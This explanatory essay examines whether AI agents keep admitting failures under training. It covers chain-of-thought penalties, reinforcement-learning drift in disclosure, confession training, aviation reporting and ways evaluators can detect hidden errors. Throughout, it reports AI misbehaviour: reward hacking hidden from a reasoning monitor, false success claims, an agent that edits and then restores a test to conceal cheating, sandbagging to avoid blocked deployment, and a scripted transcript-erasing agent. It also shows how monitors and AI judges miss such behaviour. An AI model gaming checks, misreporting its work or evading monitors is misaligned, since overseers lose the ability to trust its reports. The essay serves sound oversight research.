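### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers can read this chain of thought for signs of trouble, and may be tempted to penalize those signs. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an early test of such penalties in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

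Researchers trained an unreleased model on coding tasks while a second model, GPT-4o, monitored its reasoning. The model sometimes found ways to collect the reward without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. In one case, it ended a program early and reported success. Its reasoning often stated the plan openly, with remarks such as "Let's hack". According to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*, penalizing such reasoning improved the results somewhat, but a significant amount of cheating remained. The monitor no longer detected this cheating because the model had stopped stating its intentions.

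This is unsurprising under the admission model. A monitor that reads only the reasoning cannot catch a shortcut that the reasoning never mentions, so d = 0, and any penalty for mentioning a shortcut favors hiding it. An AI model could also avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut, but it would then lose the reward the shortcut earns.

Cundy and Gleave point out that Baker and colleagues used the monitor's verdict directly in the reward and kept the true record of cheating for evaluation. They could tell from that record that cheating had continued. A developer with only the monitor would have seen fewer alarms and might have concluded that the penalty had worked. OpenAI advised other developers to avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought until they understand its effects better.

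Google later found a similar pattern in a run that nobody had designed to test it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally fell on a model's written reasoning too. The run was small, and no released model came out of it. A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these changes over the course of training:

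| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 36.4% in the last row is the share of the model's hacks that were silent, not the share of its tasks. The first row also needs care, because it measures wording. Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the second row. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 silent and 89 open, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, but open ones would have fallen by only about 10%. The model probably also wrote less about the hacks it did mention.

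In a comparison run where the reward did not depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant during training. This supports Google's conclusion that penalizing the reasoning reduced these mentions. It does not show that the penalty caused more hacking, since models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

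Other models might respond less strongly. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their chain of thought. A model with less control might be less able to stop mentioning the shortcut while still using it. But OpenAI's model did this in 2025, so the effect isn't limited to Gemini.

### Lies and shortcuts are not honest mistakes

The models in these experiments lied or cheated, while an agent that installs the wrong release has made an honest mistake. This difference makes the results less informative about recoverable mistakes in some ways and more informative in others.

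An agent that hides a shortcut keeps the reward the shortcut earned, which may decide whether it passes the whole task, while an agent that hides a repaired mistake only avoids the deduction for it. Jin and colleagues' reward would deduct only 0.08 points for the failed installation, so an agent would gain little by hiding it even if hiding worked. An agent also has to detect a mistake before it can hide it, whereas a model that writes "Let's hack" before taking a shortcut has already identified the shortcut.

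On the other hand, penalizing an agent's honest mistakes could put more pressure on it to hide them in its report than a penalty for cheating would. A model can stop cheating if honest work earns more reward, but an agent can't avoid every mistake, even if it reads the notes first and checks its work. Once it is as careful as it can be, training can change only what it reports.

The source a grader uses to find errors matters more than either of these differences. Jin and colleagues count failed commands in the record of the run, so the agent loses the same amount of reward whatever it writes. That penalty may discourage useful attempts, but it gives the agent no reason to leave the failure out of its report. The agent has an incentive to hide errors when a grader deducts points for those disclosed in the report or the reasoning and would otherwise miss some of them.

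These experiments are therefore good evidence that training can change a model's statements about its behaviour without changing the behaviour to match. They are much weaker evidence about how often this would happen with recoverable mistakes, because none of them penalized a model for admitting a mistake it had repaired.

### Children in two schools

Research on children comes closer to honest mistakes in one respect, because some of the children went to a school that punished such mistakes. Talwar and Lee (2011), in *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty*, compared three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in the same West African neighbourhood. According to the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011), teachers at one school routinely beat, slapped or pinched children in public for offences as minor as forgetting a pencil,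 while those at the other used time-outs and scolding, and sent children to the principal for more serious offences.

Each child played a guessing game with an adult, who told the child not to peek at a toy and then left the room. A hidden camera showed that most children at both schools peeked. When the adult came back and asked whether they had peeked, 94% of the peekers from the punitive school lied, compared with 54% from the other school, according to Church. The liars from the punitive school were also better at keeping up the lie. When asked what the toy was, they were more likely to give a wrong answer on purpose or pretend not to know, while other children blurted out its name.

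Comparing c with d × p doesn't explain this difference. Harsher punishment raises the penalty for peeking whether a child admits it or an adult finds out, and if both penalties rise in proportion, the choice with the lower expected penalty stays the same. Adding h, which for a child could be a reluctance to lie, explains the difference. Suppose that children think they have a 50% chance of being found out, and that a scolding is a penalty of 1 and a beating is a penalty of 5. Lying lowers the expected penalty by 0.5 at the gentler school and by 2.5 at the harsher one. A child whose reluctance to lie is equivalent to a penalty of 1 would confess at the first school and lie at the second.

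But the study was a natural experiment in which the researchers did not assign children to schools, so the families who chose the punitive school may have differed from the others. Some may have punished their children harshly at home, in which case the lying might have had little to do with the school. With only one school of each kind, any other difference between the two could also have affected the result.

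Related research makes some of these explanations less likely. McGill University describes a study of 63 slightly older children at two West African private schools with a similar contrast in discipline. The families lived in the same neighbourhood, and the parents were largely civil servants, professionals and merchants. The results suggested that harsh punishment may harm children's verbal intelligence and executive function, the mental skills used in planning and self-control. If so, the better liars at the punitive school were probably not just more able children. But neither study rules out differences in how parents treated their children.

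The test also involved disobedience (peeking after being told not to), while the punishments that make the study relevant were for honest mistakes such as forgetting a pencil. Talwar and Lee did not test whether the children would also have lied about a forgotten pencil.

Talwar later led an experiment that varied what the adult told the child. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work* reports that 251 of the 372 children peeked. Pacific Standard's *Yes, Mom and Dad, I Lied Sometimes* reports that telling children that honesty was right, or that it would please the adult, promoted truth-telling much more than focusing on punishment did. Threatening punishment made the consequences of having peeked worse, while the appeals to honesty gave children a reason not to lie about it even if no one would ever find out.

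## Whether agents keep admitting failure when only success is rewarded

Much of today's training relies on outcome rewards, which don't depend on whether the model admits a failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that whether a model that already admitted its failures kept doing so under such training depended largely on chance.

### A number puzzle and a model that owns up

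The main task is a puzzle called Countdown. The model gets four numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. With 3, 5, 18 and 19 and a target of 10, for example, 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)) works. A program can check any answer exactly, so it is always clear whether the model failed.

Feng and colleagues first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to admit failure by fine-tuning it on 865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports. To make each report, they had a model try to solve a puzzle with an impossible target, stopped it after at least eight attempts, and added a short, truthful ending saying that it had not found a solution.

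Reinforcement learning then ran for 300 updates, each based on eight attempts at each of four puzzles. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle. Training used a group relative method without dividing by the standard deviation. It also omitted the penalty for drifting from the starting model, a penalty that had helped keep Cundy and Gleave's models honest.

Feng and colleagues gave each trained model 20 fixed puzzles and measured the share of its wrong answers that disclosed failure. One response that counts as disclosure said that its last attempt came to −3 instead of 10 and that the search had found no exact solution. Wrong answers that left their correctness unstated or claimed success did not count. For example, one response submitted an expression that comes to 22 without saying whether it was right, and another said "Yes!", included a false verification, and submitted an expression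 that comes to 15.

### Similar skill, very different reports

They ran the training 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the puzzles and the model's sampling. The trained models succeeded on 34.0% to 49.0% of attempts. Their disclosure rates ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, with a standard deviation 3.9 times that of the solve rate. Models with higher solve rates did not tend to have higher or lower disclosure rates.

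The average disclosure rate fell only slightly, from 67.7% for the starting model to 62.8% after training, with ten runs ending above the starting level and ten below. This drop may partly be an artefact, because the researchers had picked the 20 puzzles on which the starting model failed and admitted it, which favours that model. The selection did not cause the variation between runs, since disclosure on 80 other puzzles ranged from 12% to 88%.

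Some of the spread comes from differences in wording, because the main detector looked for phrases such as "unable to find" and "closest". With the broadest detector, the standard deviation fell from 18.5 points to 11.3, which is still large.

| Model and task | Runs | Disclosure | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% |
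| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0–98.6% | 46.0–61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77.0% | 15.0–56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% |

The two larger models also varied more in how many puzzles they solved, so they are weaker evidence that disclosure is especially unstable. The 32B model was not fine-tuned on failure reports and admitted failures because its prompt told it to, which suggests that the instability does not come from the artificial way the smaller models learned to admit failure. Its range in the table is conservative, and readers who did not know which run they were judging put it at 17.3–100%.

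False success claims also varied, making up between 9% and 28% of the 1.5B models' finished failures and between 2% and 59% of the 7B models'. A developer who trained the 7B model once and checked only its solve rate could not tell where in that range its rate of false claims fell.

After 300 steps, disclosure was unstable but had not generally declined. It could still decline with longer training, at least in the smallest model. Three of the 1.5B runs continued to step 600, and all three ended with disclosure below 4% (10–22% on the broadest detector). At that point, disclosure in five 7B runs still ranged from 0% to 91.8%.

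The effect isn't universal. A different algorithm, PPO, gave a much narrower range of 67.3–81.4% over eight runs, and small tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the large spread. The tasks are short puzzles, and the admissions are about attempts that failed outright. Nobody has run the same test on an agent that breaks something, repairs it and then writes a report.

### How identical training ends in different places

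Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Feng and colleagues changed only how the hardware split each batch of calculations, which leaves the mathematics of the training the same. Disclosure ranged from 18.6% to 84.8% across six ways of splitting the batches. Repeated runs with the same split were identical.

The final disclosure rate isn't settled early in a run. Researchers saved one run halfway through and finished it ten times with fresh random sampling, and the final rates ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, which had a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

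The problem isn't limited to admissions. In another experiment, half of the fine-tuning examples, chosen regardless of success, began with "Thanks for the question." After reinforcement learning, the models used the phrase in anywhere from 0% to 90% of responses. Feng and colleagues then added a marker to each puzzle indicating whether to use the phrase, and trained the model to follow it. In 19 of the 20 runs, the model did so perfectly. A habit seems to persist when training ties it to a clear cue, and to drift otherwise.

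### Blame that lands on the admission

Agents may admit failure less often because an honest report in a failed attempt receives the same negative advantage as the rest of the attempt. Feng and colleagues call this collateral credit. They checked 517 groups of attempts in which it could operate, and it counted against reporting in all of them.

This sounds damning, but silence and false claims after a failed search get the same blame. Suppose the model admits failure 70% of the time and stays silent 30% of the time, and every failed attempt has an advantage of −0.5. If q is the probability of admitting, an admission changes the log-odds of admitting by −0.5 × (1 − q) and a silent ending changes them by +0.5 × q. The average change is

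0.7 × (−0.15) + 0.3 × (+0.35) = 0

The blame therefore doesn't push the habit consistently up or down. But each update uses only a few samples, so chance shifts the habit one way or the other, and the next samples come from the altered model. Runs would then drift apart while their average stayed fairly steady. In the 20 runs, the standard deviation rose from 6.1 points at step 15 to 18.5 at step 300, while the average stayed between 62.8% and 70.8%.

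This account is simplified, and some pressure against admitting failure probably remains. Admitting failure ends the search, while an agent that keeps trying might find the answer and earn the reward. Training also reinforces claims of success in the attempts where they are true.

To test whether blame for failure suppresses disclosure, Feng and colleagues shielded the words of the report from that blame. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, disclosure rose in every pair, by an average of 19 points. The average gain was only about 5 points in larger experiments with 15 and 20 pairs, and there was no gain in a 20-pair experiment on the shortest-path task. None of these results could rule out chance. Removing the blame for failure altogether did not reduce the spread between runs either, and it lowered the solve rate by about 6 points. Collateral blame may well prevent some admissions, but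 it does not explain why one run keeps admitting failure and another stops.

### When the reward pays for a bluff

Disclosure can drift in this way because the Countdown reward does not depend on it. When the dishonest answer earns a reward, the result is much more predictable. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a program has a bug. A model that answers "buggy" earns r only if it supplies an input on which the program fails. A model that answers "correct" earns b without any check, even if the program is buggy.

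If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, the honest answer pays better on a buggy program when

p × r > b

One of their models found a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so the reward for "buggy" had to be about 1.36 times the reward for "correct". Across programming, logic puzzles and school mathematics, honesty dipped in some runs above the threshold but had not collapsed by the end of any of them. It did collapse in most runs well below the threshold. But when the reward for "buggy" was about three times the threshold, two programming models called roughly half of the correct programs buggy.

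On one of the logic tasks, a simple probe could still recover the true answer from a collapsed model's internal activity, so the model had stopped giving the honest verdict without losing the information behind it. Bottman and Oblomkov also found a way to train with a lower reward for honesty. They rewarded honest answers highly until the model became better at supporting them, then lowered the reward. One model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest, at a ratio where the same model fell to 4–15% when trained there from the start.

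### Where an admission gets lost

To admit a failure, a model has to check its answer, reach a point where a report could begin, start the report and finish it. Feng and colleagues cut off failed Countdown responses after the last attempt and let the models continue, to find out which of these steps fails.

Disclosure in the main set-up rose from 71% to 76% with nothing added. Adding a paragraph break raised it to 83% and roughly halved the spread between runs. The failure reports in the fine-tuning data began with that break, so it works as a reminder of the format. Also inserting a message that a checker had found the attempt wrong made no consistent difference. Supplying the first two words of an admission raised disclosure by a further 14 points.

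An agent that has failed to notice its error should respond to being told about it. These models responded more to a paragraph break that gave them a place to report the error, much as Gemini became more honest when Sethi and colleagues required a status line. This suggests that the models lacked the habit of reporting errors more than they lacked evidence of them. The result is not conclusive, because a message inserted by someone else may not work like the model's own recognition of an error, and the models almost never produced the paragraph break themselves at that point.

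In another puzzle, which involved filling in a grid, the problem arose at an earlier stage, because the models rarely checked their grids until the training examples included checks. A developer who wants models to admit failure reliably may need to fix different stages for different tasks.

### Holding the model near its starting point

One remedy is to bring back the penalty for drifting, which Feng and colleagues call reference anchoring. They applied it only to failed responses in the correct format. For each token, let r be the logarithm of the starting model's probability divided by the trained model's probability. The penalty is proportional to

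β(eʳ − r − 1)

with β = 0.04. It is zero where the two models agree. Before multiplying by β, it is about 0.31 for a token that has become half as likely, and 0.19 for one that has become twice as likely.

| Setting | Spread in disclosure, relative to no anchoring | Average disclosure, without → with | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Countdown | 47% | 63% → 68% | −6.0 points |
| 1.5B, shortest path | 30% | No established change | −8.3 points |
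| 7B, Countdown | 32% | 32% → 80% | +6.9 points |

Anchoring made the runs much more alike in every setting, partly because it slowed learning. An unanchored 1.5B model reaches the anchored models' solve rate after about 150 steps. The spread in disclosure is 13.9 points at that stage, compared with 18.9 at the end and 8.9 with anchoring. By that comparison, slower learning accounts for about half of the reduction in spread.

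The 7B result casts doubt on the claim that training doesn't change average disclosure. Anchoring, which keeps a model close to its starting behavior, more than doubled disclosure, so ordinary training had probably lowered it substantially. A broader detector also found more disclosure with anchoring, though the gap was smaller (84% with anchoring and 52% without). "Unstable but not declining" therefore describes the 1.5B model better than the 7B model.

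Anchoring only the last few sentences, to leave the problem-solving free to improve, had no detectable effect, though the penalty then covered so few words that it may have been too weak. Anchoring only the failed reasoning worked about as well as anchoring the whole response, and reduced the number of puzzles solved by about as much.

When researchers switched the anchor off halfway, later runs diverged about twice as much as when they left it on. Adding the anchor halfway through ordinary training did not reliably help.

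False success claims made up 18% of the 1.5B models' failures with or without anchoring, but at 7B they fell from 27% to 14% with anchoring. Feng and colleagues also cite a preliminary study in which penalties for drifting made models' written reasoning less faithful in programming tasks that allowed cheating. I would treat anchoring as a way to keep a reporting habit that a developer has already tested and likes, with drawbacks that vary by model.

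### Paying for honesty separately

The simplest way to keep agents admitting failure is to reward admissions directly. In Feng and colleagues' programming experiments, this could increase or restore reporting while the model still reported some failures, but it could not bring back reports the model had stopped producing.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the task. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it receives a message requesting a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. In the admission model, this sets the penalty for admitting an error to zero and adds a reward for telling the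 truth.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a model on such tasks, using a weak grader to score both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with some of its answers, yet its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed to nearly every failure. OpenAI did not run a comparison that kept the weak grader but removed the reward for confessing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward.

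*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why an honest confession might earn more reward than a lie even when the grader is weak. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. If a lie in the confession also works half the time, but the grader accepts a truthful confession more than half the time, the model does better by confessing truthfully. A truthful confession can be easier for the grader to accept because a model that cheated on purpose can easily show how it did so.

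This argument is weaker for honest mistakes, because a model can't report an error it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from errors the model did not realize it had made. Asking for a confession would therefore do little when an agent adds up half a sales table and believes it has included every row, unless the request prompts it to look again.

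Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all responses, including the good ones, so it makes confessions look more complete than they are. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination (making things up):

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
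|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed falsely in about a fifth of the responses that contained none. Someone reading these confessions would catch most of the hallucinations but spend a lot of time on false alarms.

In their January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. That is useful, but it could reflect greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty. The results seemed to get worse on a test in which the model deliberately answered badly because a high score would have stopped its deployment. It often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason, which is what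 an evaluator looking for concealment most needs to know.

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model asked to confess may answer the questions honestly but leave out anything it wasn't asked about. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the question, and that a harmless control model confessed to specific bad goals that nobody had given it.

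Confession training also changes the model that does the work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a small add-on to report honestly. The add-on stays off while the main model works, so training it cannot alter the main model's behaviour.

### What aviation protects, and what it doesn't

Pilots have had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted people to report their own mistakes, but it also punishes violations. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA recognized that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting a reporting programme, so it asked NASA to collect the reports instead.

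The rules appear in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still make a formal finding, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
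- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA passes them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. NASA also bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline while they handle reports.

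The FAA's protection for pilots who report goes further than OpenAI's confessions do. A pilot who stays silent risks the full penalty if the FAA finds out, while one who reports usually escapes the fine even then, so reporting is worthwhile even when discovery is unlikely. Under OpenAI's method, a model loses the same reward for an answer the grader catches whether or not it confesses. This keeps up the pressure to avoid errors. The FAA maintains that pressure by protecting only inadvertent violations and only people with a clean recent record.

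NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month through the system and has received over 2.3 million in total. These numbers do not show what share of mistakes people report, or how many they would report without protection. The FAA evidently still supports the approach. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes the agency's October 2026 order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share.

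Anonymity means little for a model, but the principle of keeping reports separate from punishment applies well to training. A developer who used confessions to decide which answers to penalize would violate that principle, and training would then teach the model that confessing leads to penalties. The FAA's distinction between inadvertent and deliberate violations is harder to copy, because a developer often can't tell which kind an agent has committed.

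The ten-day rule gives pilots a stronger reason to look for unnoticed mistakes than confession training gives models. A pilot who overlooks something obvious can lose the protection. Confession training gives a model some reason to check its work, because an inaccurate account scores badly, but only where the grader can recognize the error the model missed.

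## How evaluators can tell fewer errors from hidden errors

A system that protects people who report their mistakes should bring in more reports, so the number of known mistakes can rise even as the work gets safer. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organizations learn, ran into this problem in a 1996 study of hospitals. Units with better leaders and working relationships had higher rates of drug errors, although she had expected them to have lower rates.

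Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes Edmondson's study of eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, investigators looked for drug errors in patients' charts, on visits to the units and in confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days, and the rate was higher where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74). Edmondson attributed this to people in the better-led units being more willing to report errors. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse who had made a mistake under a stricter manager describes being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

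Two other findings support this reading. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but at 0.31 with errors that chart review also found. If the well-led units had really made more errors, chart review should have found more there too.

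With only eight units, though, the gap between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. Edmondson acknowledged that the study could not separate actual errors from detected ones. The study gives a good reason to distrust a low error count, but it does not show that the open units made fewer errors.

### One count and two unknowns

Leaving aside false confessions, the number of errors that agents report is

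reported errors = actual errors × share reported

Suppose agents report 40 errors in 1,000 tasks. They may have made 50 errors and reported 80% of them, or made 200 and reported 20%. Both cases produce the same count, so evaluators can't distinguish them from the count alone.

Evaluators can't tell fewer errors from hidden errors by report counts alone. If reports fall from 40 to 20 after a change in training, the agents may be making half as many errors or admitting half as large a share of them. A small change in that share affects the count most when the share is low. According to *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, hospital reporting systems capture only about 1% of medication errors. If that share rose to 2%, reports would double even if the number of errors stayed the same.

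An evaluator therefore needs a second measurement. The evaluator can either count errors without relying on the agent or measure what share of already known errors the agent reports.

### Checking what the agent left behind

The most direct check compares the state of the environment at the end of a run with what the task required. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, applied this check to AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping. When an agent finishes, it can record the result as "success" or "fail", and a program then checks the apps' databases. Agents recorded a result in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) they recorded "success".

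That rate applies only to some of the runs. Advani kept the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, left out two that always wrote "success", and dropped 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. The models, such as GPT-4o, are also old. On tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, newer models claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks. The simulated telecom customer can check the result independently, which may discourage false claims. But telecom is only one domain, with 15 false claims, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

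These false claims may be mistakes rather than concealment. In AppWorld, agents that falsely claimed success typically read a lot of data, changed nothing and declared the task complete. On the easiest tasks, they made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. Many of the agents that falsely claimed success may have stopped too early to find out that they had failed.

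A check of the final state misses any mistake that the agent repaired, and those mistakes matter most here. It can also miss an email sent to the wrong person, which may leave the user's files exactly as they should be. Deliberate tampering can go undetected too. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) kept a signed log of every tool call and stored the log where coding agents could not reach it. In three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited a test to make it pass, ran the tests and then restored the file, so the final files showed no sign of the edit.

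The check can also be wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that at least 5 of the 25 tools for changing data in one benchmark did not behave as described. It recommends checking the stored data instead of a tool's success message.

A complete log solves some of these problems, but an evaluator still has to compare the log with the agent's report. In a pilot with a small model, Ghosh used a rule based only on the agent's actions. The rule labelled nine runs as false claims of completion, but in all nine the agent had edited a test and said so in its report.

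### What AI judges miss

Reading every log takes too long, so developers often ask another AI model to judge whether a run succeeded. Advani measured how well such judges detect false successes using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The judge gives each run a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen run from the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that false successes tend to get lower suspicion scores than the runs they are compared with.

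The best judge on AppWorld was GPT-4o, which scored 0.54 with a reminder that merely reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27 with the same reminder.

This result is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task but measured how well they separated false successes from honest failures. The agent had not completed the task in either kind of run, so a perfect judge would say "no" with equal confidence every time and score 0.5.

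The tau2-bench test is fairer because it compared false successes with real ones. No judge scored above 0.64, and supplying the full task requirements didn't help. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that each method ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. But half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms, and it was trained on agents that had no incentive to evade it. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, both the classifier and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases.

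Judges can also do very well. In Ghosh's study, an AI judge caught all 55 cases in which an agent cheated on a programming task and flagged at most 5 of 202 honest runs, though the cheating was plain in the code and the agents described it in their final reports. A judge also depends on the transcript it reads. Ghosh scripted an agent to steal a login credential and then erase the theft from its own transcript. A keyword search standing in for a judge missed the theft in that transcript but caught it in a copy the agent couldn't reach. Sonnet, a real model, never altered its transcript in 40 runs.

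A judge's accuracy therefore doesn't carry over from one agent to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues this formally, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports it for successive versions of an agent. This is a serious problem for comparisons before and after training. Suppose an old and a new agent each make 100 false claims, and the judge catches 60 from the old one but only 30 from the new one, which writes more confidently. The number of detected false claims would fall by half even though the actual number hadn't changed. Checking a random sample of each agent's runs against ground truth would reveal that the judge misses more of the new agent's false claims.

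### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two imperfect detectors can be more informative than one because their overlap shows how much each of them misses. Biologists developed the method to count animals. If one detector finds n₁ errors, another finds n₂ and m errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose an automatic search of the logs finds 60 errors, and a person inspecting the agents' files finds 50, including 15 of those 60. The person therefore found 25% of the errors from the log search. If the person's 50 errors are also 25% of all errors, the total is about 200. The two lists contain only 95 different errors, so both methods missed about 105. If the agents reported 40 errors, they reported about 20% of the total.

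*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) tested the formula on workplace deaths in Norway. Over four years, the labour inspectorate recorded 171 deaths and the mortality register recorded 141, with 98 in both. The formula gives a total of 246, the same number found by combining four registers. The exact match is partly luck, since another pair of registers gave 265. The combined count also excludes any death that all four registers missed.

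Voluntary reports can serve as one of the detectors. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* (Rey, Gras and colleagues, 2022) found 445 cases of kidney injury caused by drugs in a French hospital's records. Staff had reported 36 cases to the national database, 27 of which were also in the hospital's records. The estimated total is 593, so staff reported about 6%. An evaluator could apply the same method to an agent's reports and an independent log.

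The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an error more or less likely to be on the other, but this is often untrue. In the French hospital, 53% of the reported cases were of the most severe grade, compared with 18% of the unreported ones. As *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains, if severe errors are easier for both detectors to find, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

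Errors hidden from both detectors also make the estimate too low. Suppose the agents made another 100 errors that left no trace in the logs or the files. The detectors would still find 60 and 50 errors, with 15 in common, so the estimate would remain 200 when the true number was 300. Concealment makes this more likely, because an agent that leaves an error out of its report may also delete it from a log it can edit.

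An evaluator cannot tell from the result alone that the estimate is wrong. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used a version of the method to count agents' actions when logs were incomplete. After 23 runs with technical faults were excluded, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs when one source was a record of the environment's final state, but in only 10 when both sources were activity logs that lost data in the same outages. The estimates from the two logs were about 54 actions too low on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, yet the typical interval was less than four actions wide.

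Theodoro counted ordinary actions that went missing by accident. An agent that hides its errors would choose which actions go missing, so evaluators should treat the estimate as a minimum unless at least one detector is beyond the agent's influence.

### Planting known faults

An evaluator who plants the faults knows exactly what there is to report. Suppose the evaluator adds 50 faults to the 1,000 tasks, and the agents report 40 errors of their own as before. If they also report 40 of the planted faults, or 80%, that suggests they made about 50 errors of their own. If they report only 10 of the planted faults, or 20%, that suggests they made about 200.

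Tests with planted faults work only if agents report those faults as readily as their own errors. Agents may report planted faults more readily, because these can be easier to notice and agents have less reason to hide mistakes they didn't make. Tests that restart an agent partway through one of its own failed runs are more realistic.

Ghosh planted faults by giving agents programming tasks with a wrong test that no correct program could pass, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks, each time by adding a special case to satisfy the wrong test. Across both versions of the instructions, the three models cheated 55 times in total. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case all 55 times. Before that request, Sonnet and the larger Opus 5.5 had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cases.

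An evaluator could have concluded from the same runs either that these agents disclose everything or that they disclose nothing. Each run normally ended as soon as the program passed, and by then the two models had usually written no text for the user, so their silence is weak evidence of hiding. Evaluators should measure reporting under the conditions in which people will use the agent, and again after asking it directly.

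### Finding out why an error went unreported

Once the evaluator knows that an agent left out an error, the evaluator can make the error more obvious to test whether the agent had noticed it. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, for example, dishonest answers disappeared when the tool clearly marked its failure.

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed before the model wrote its report. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses. An instruction to disclose limitations cut this to 9.3%, and a form with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut it to 0.8%.

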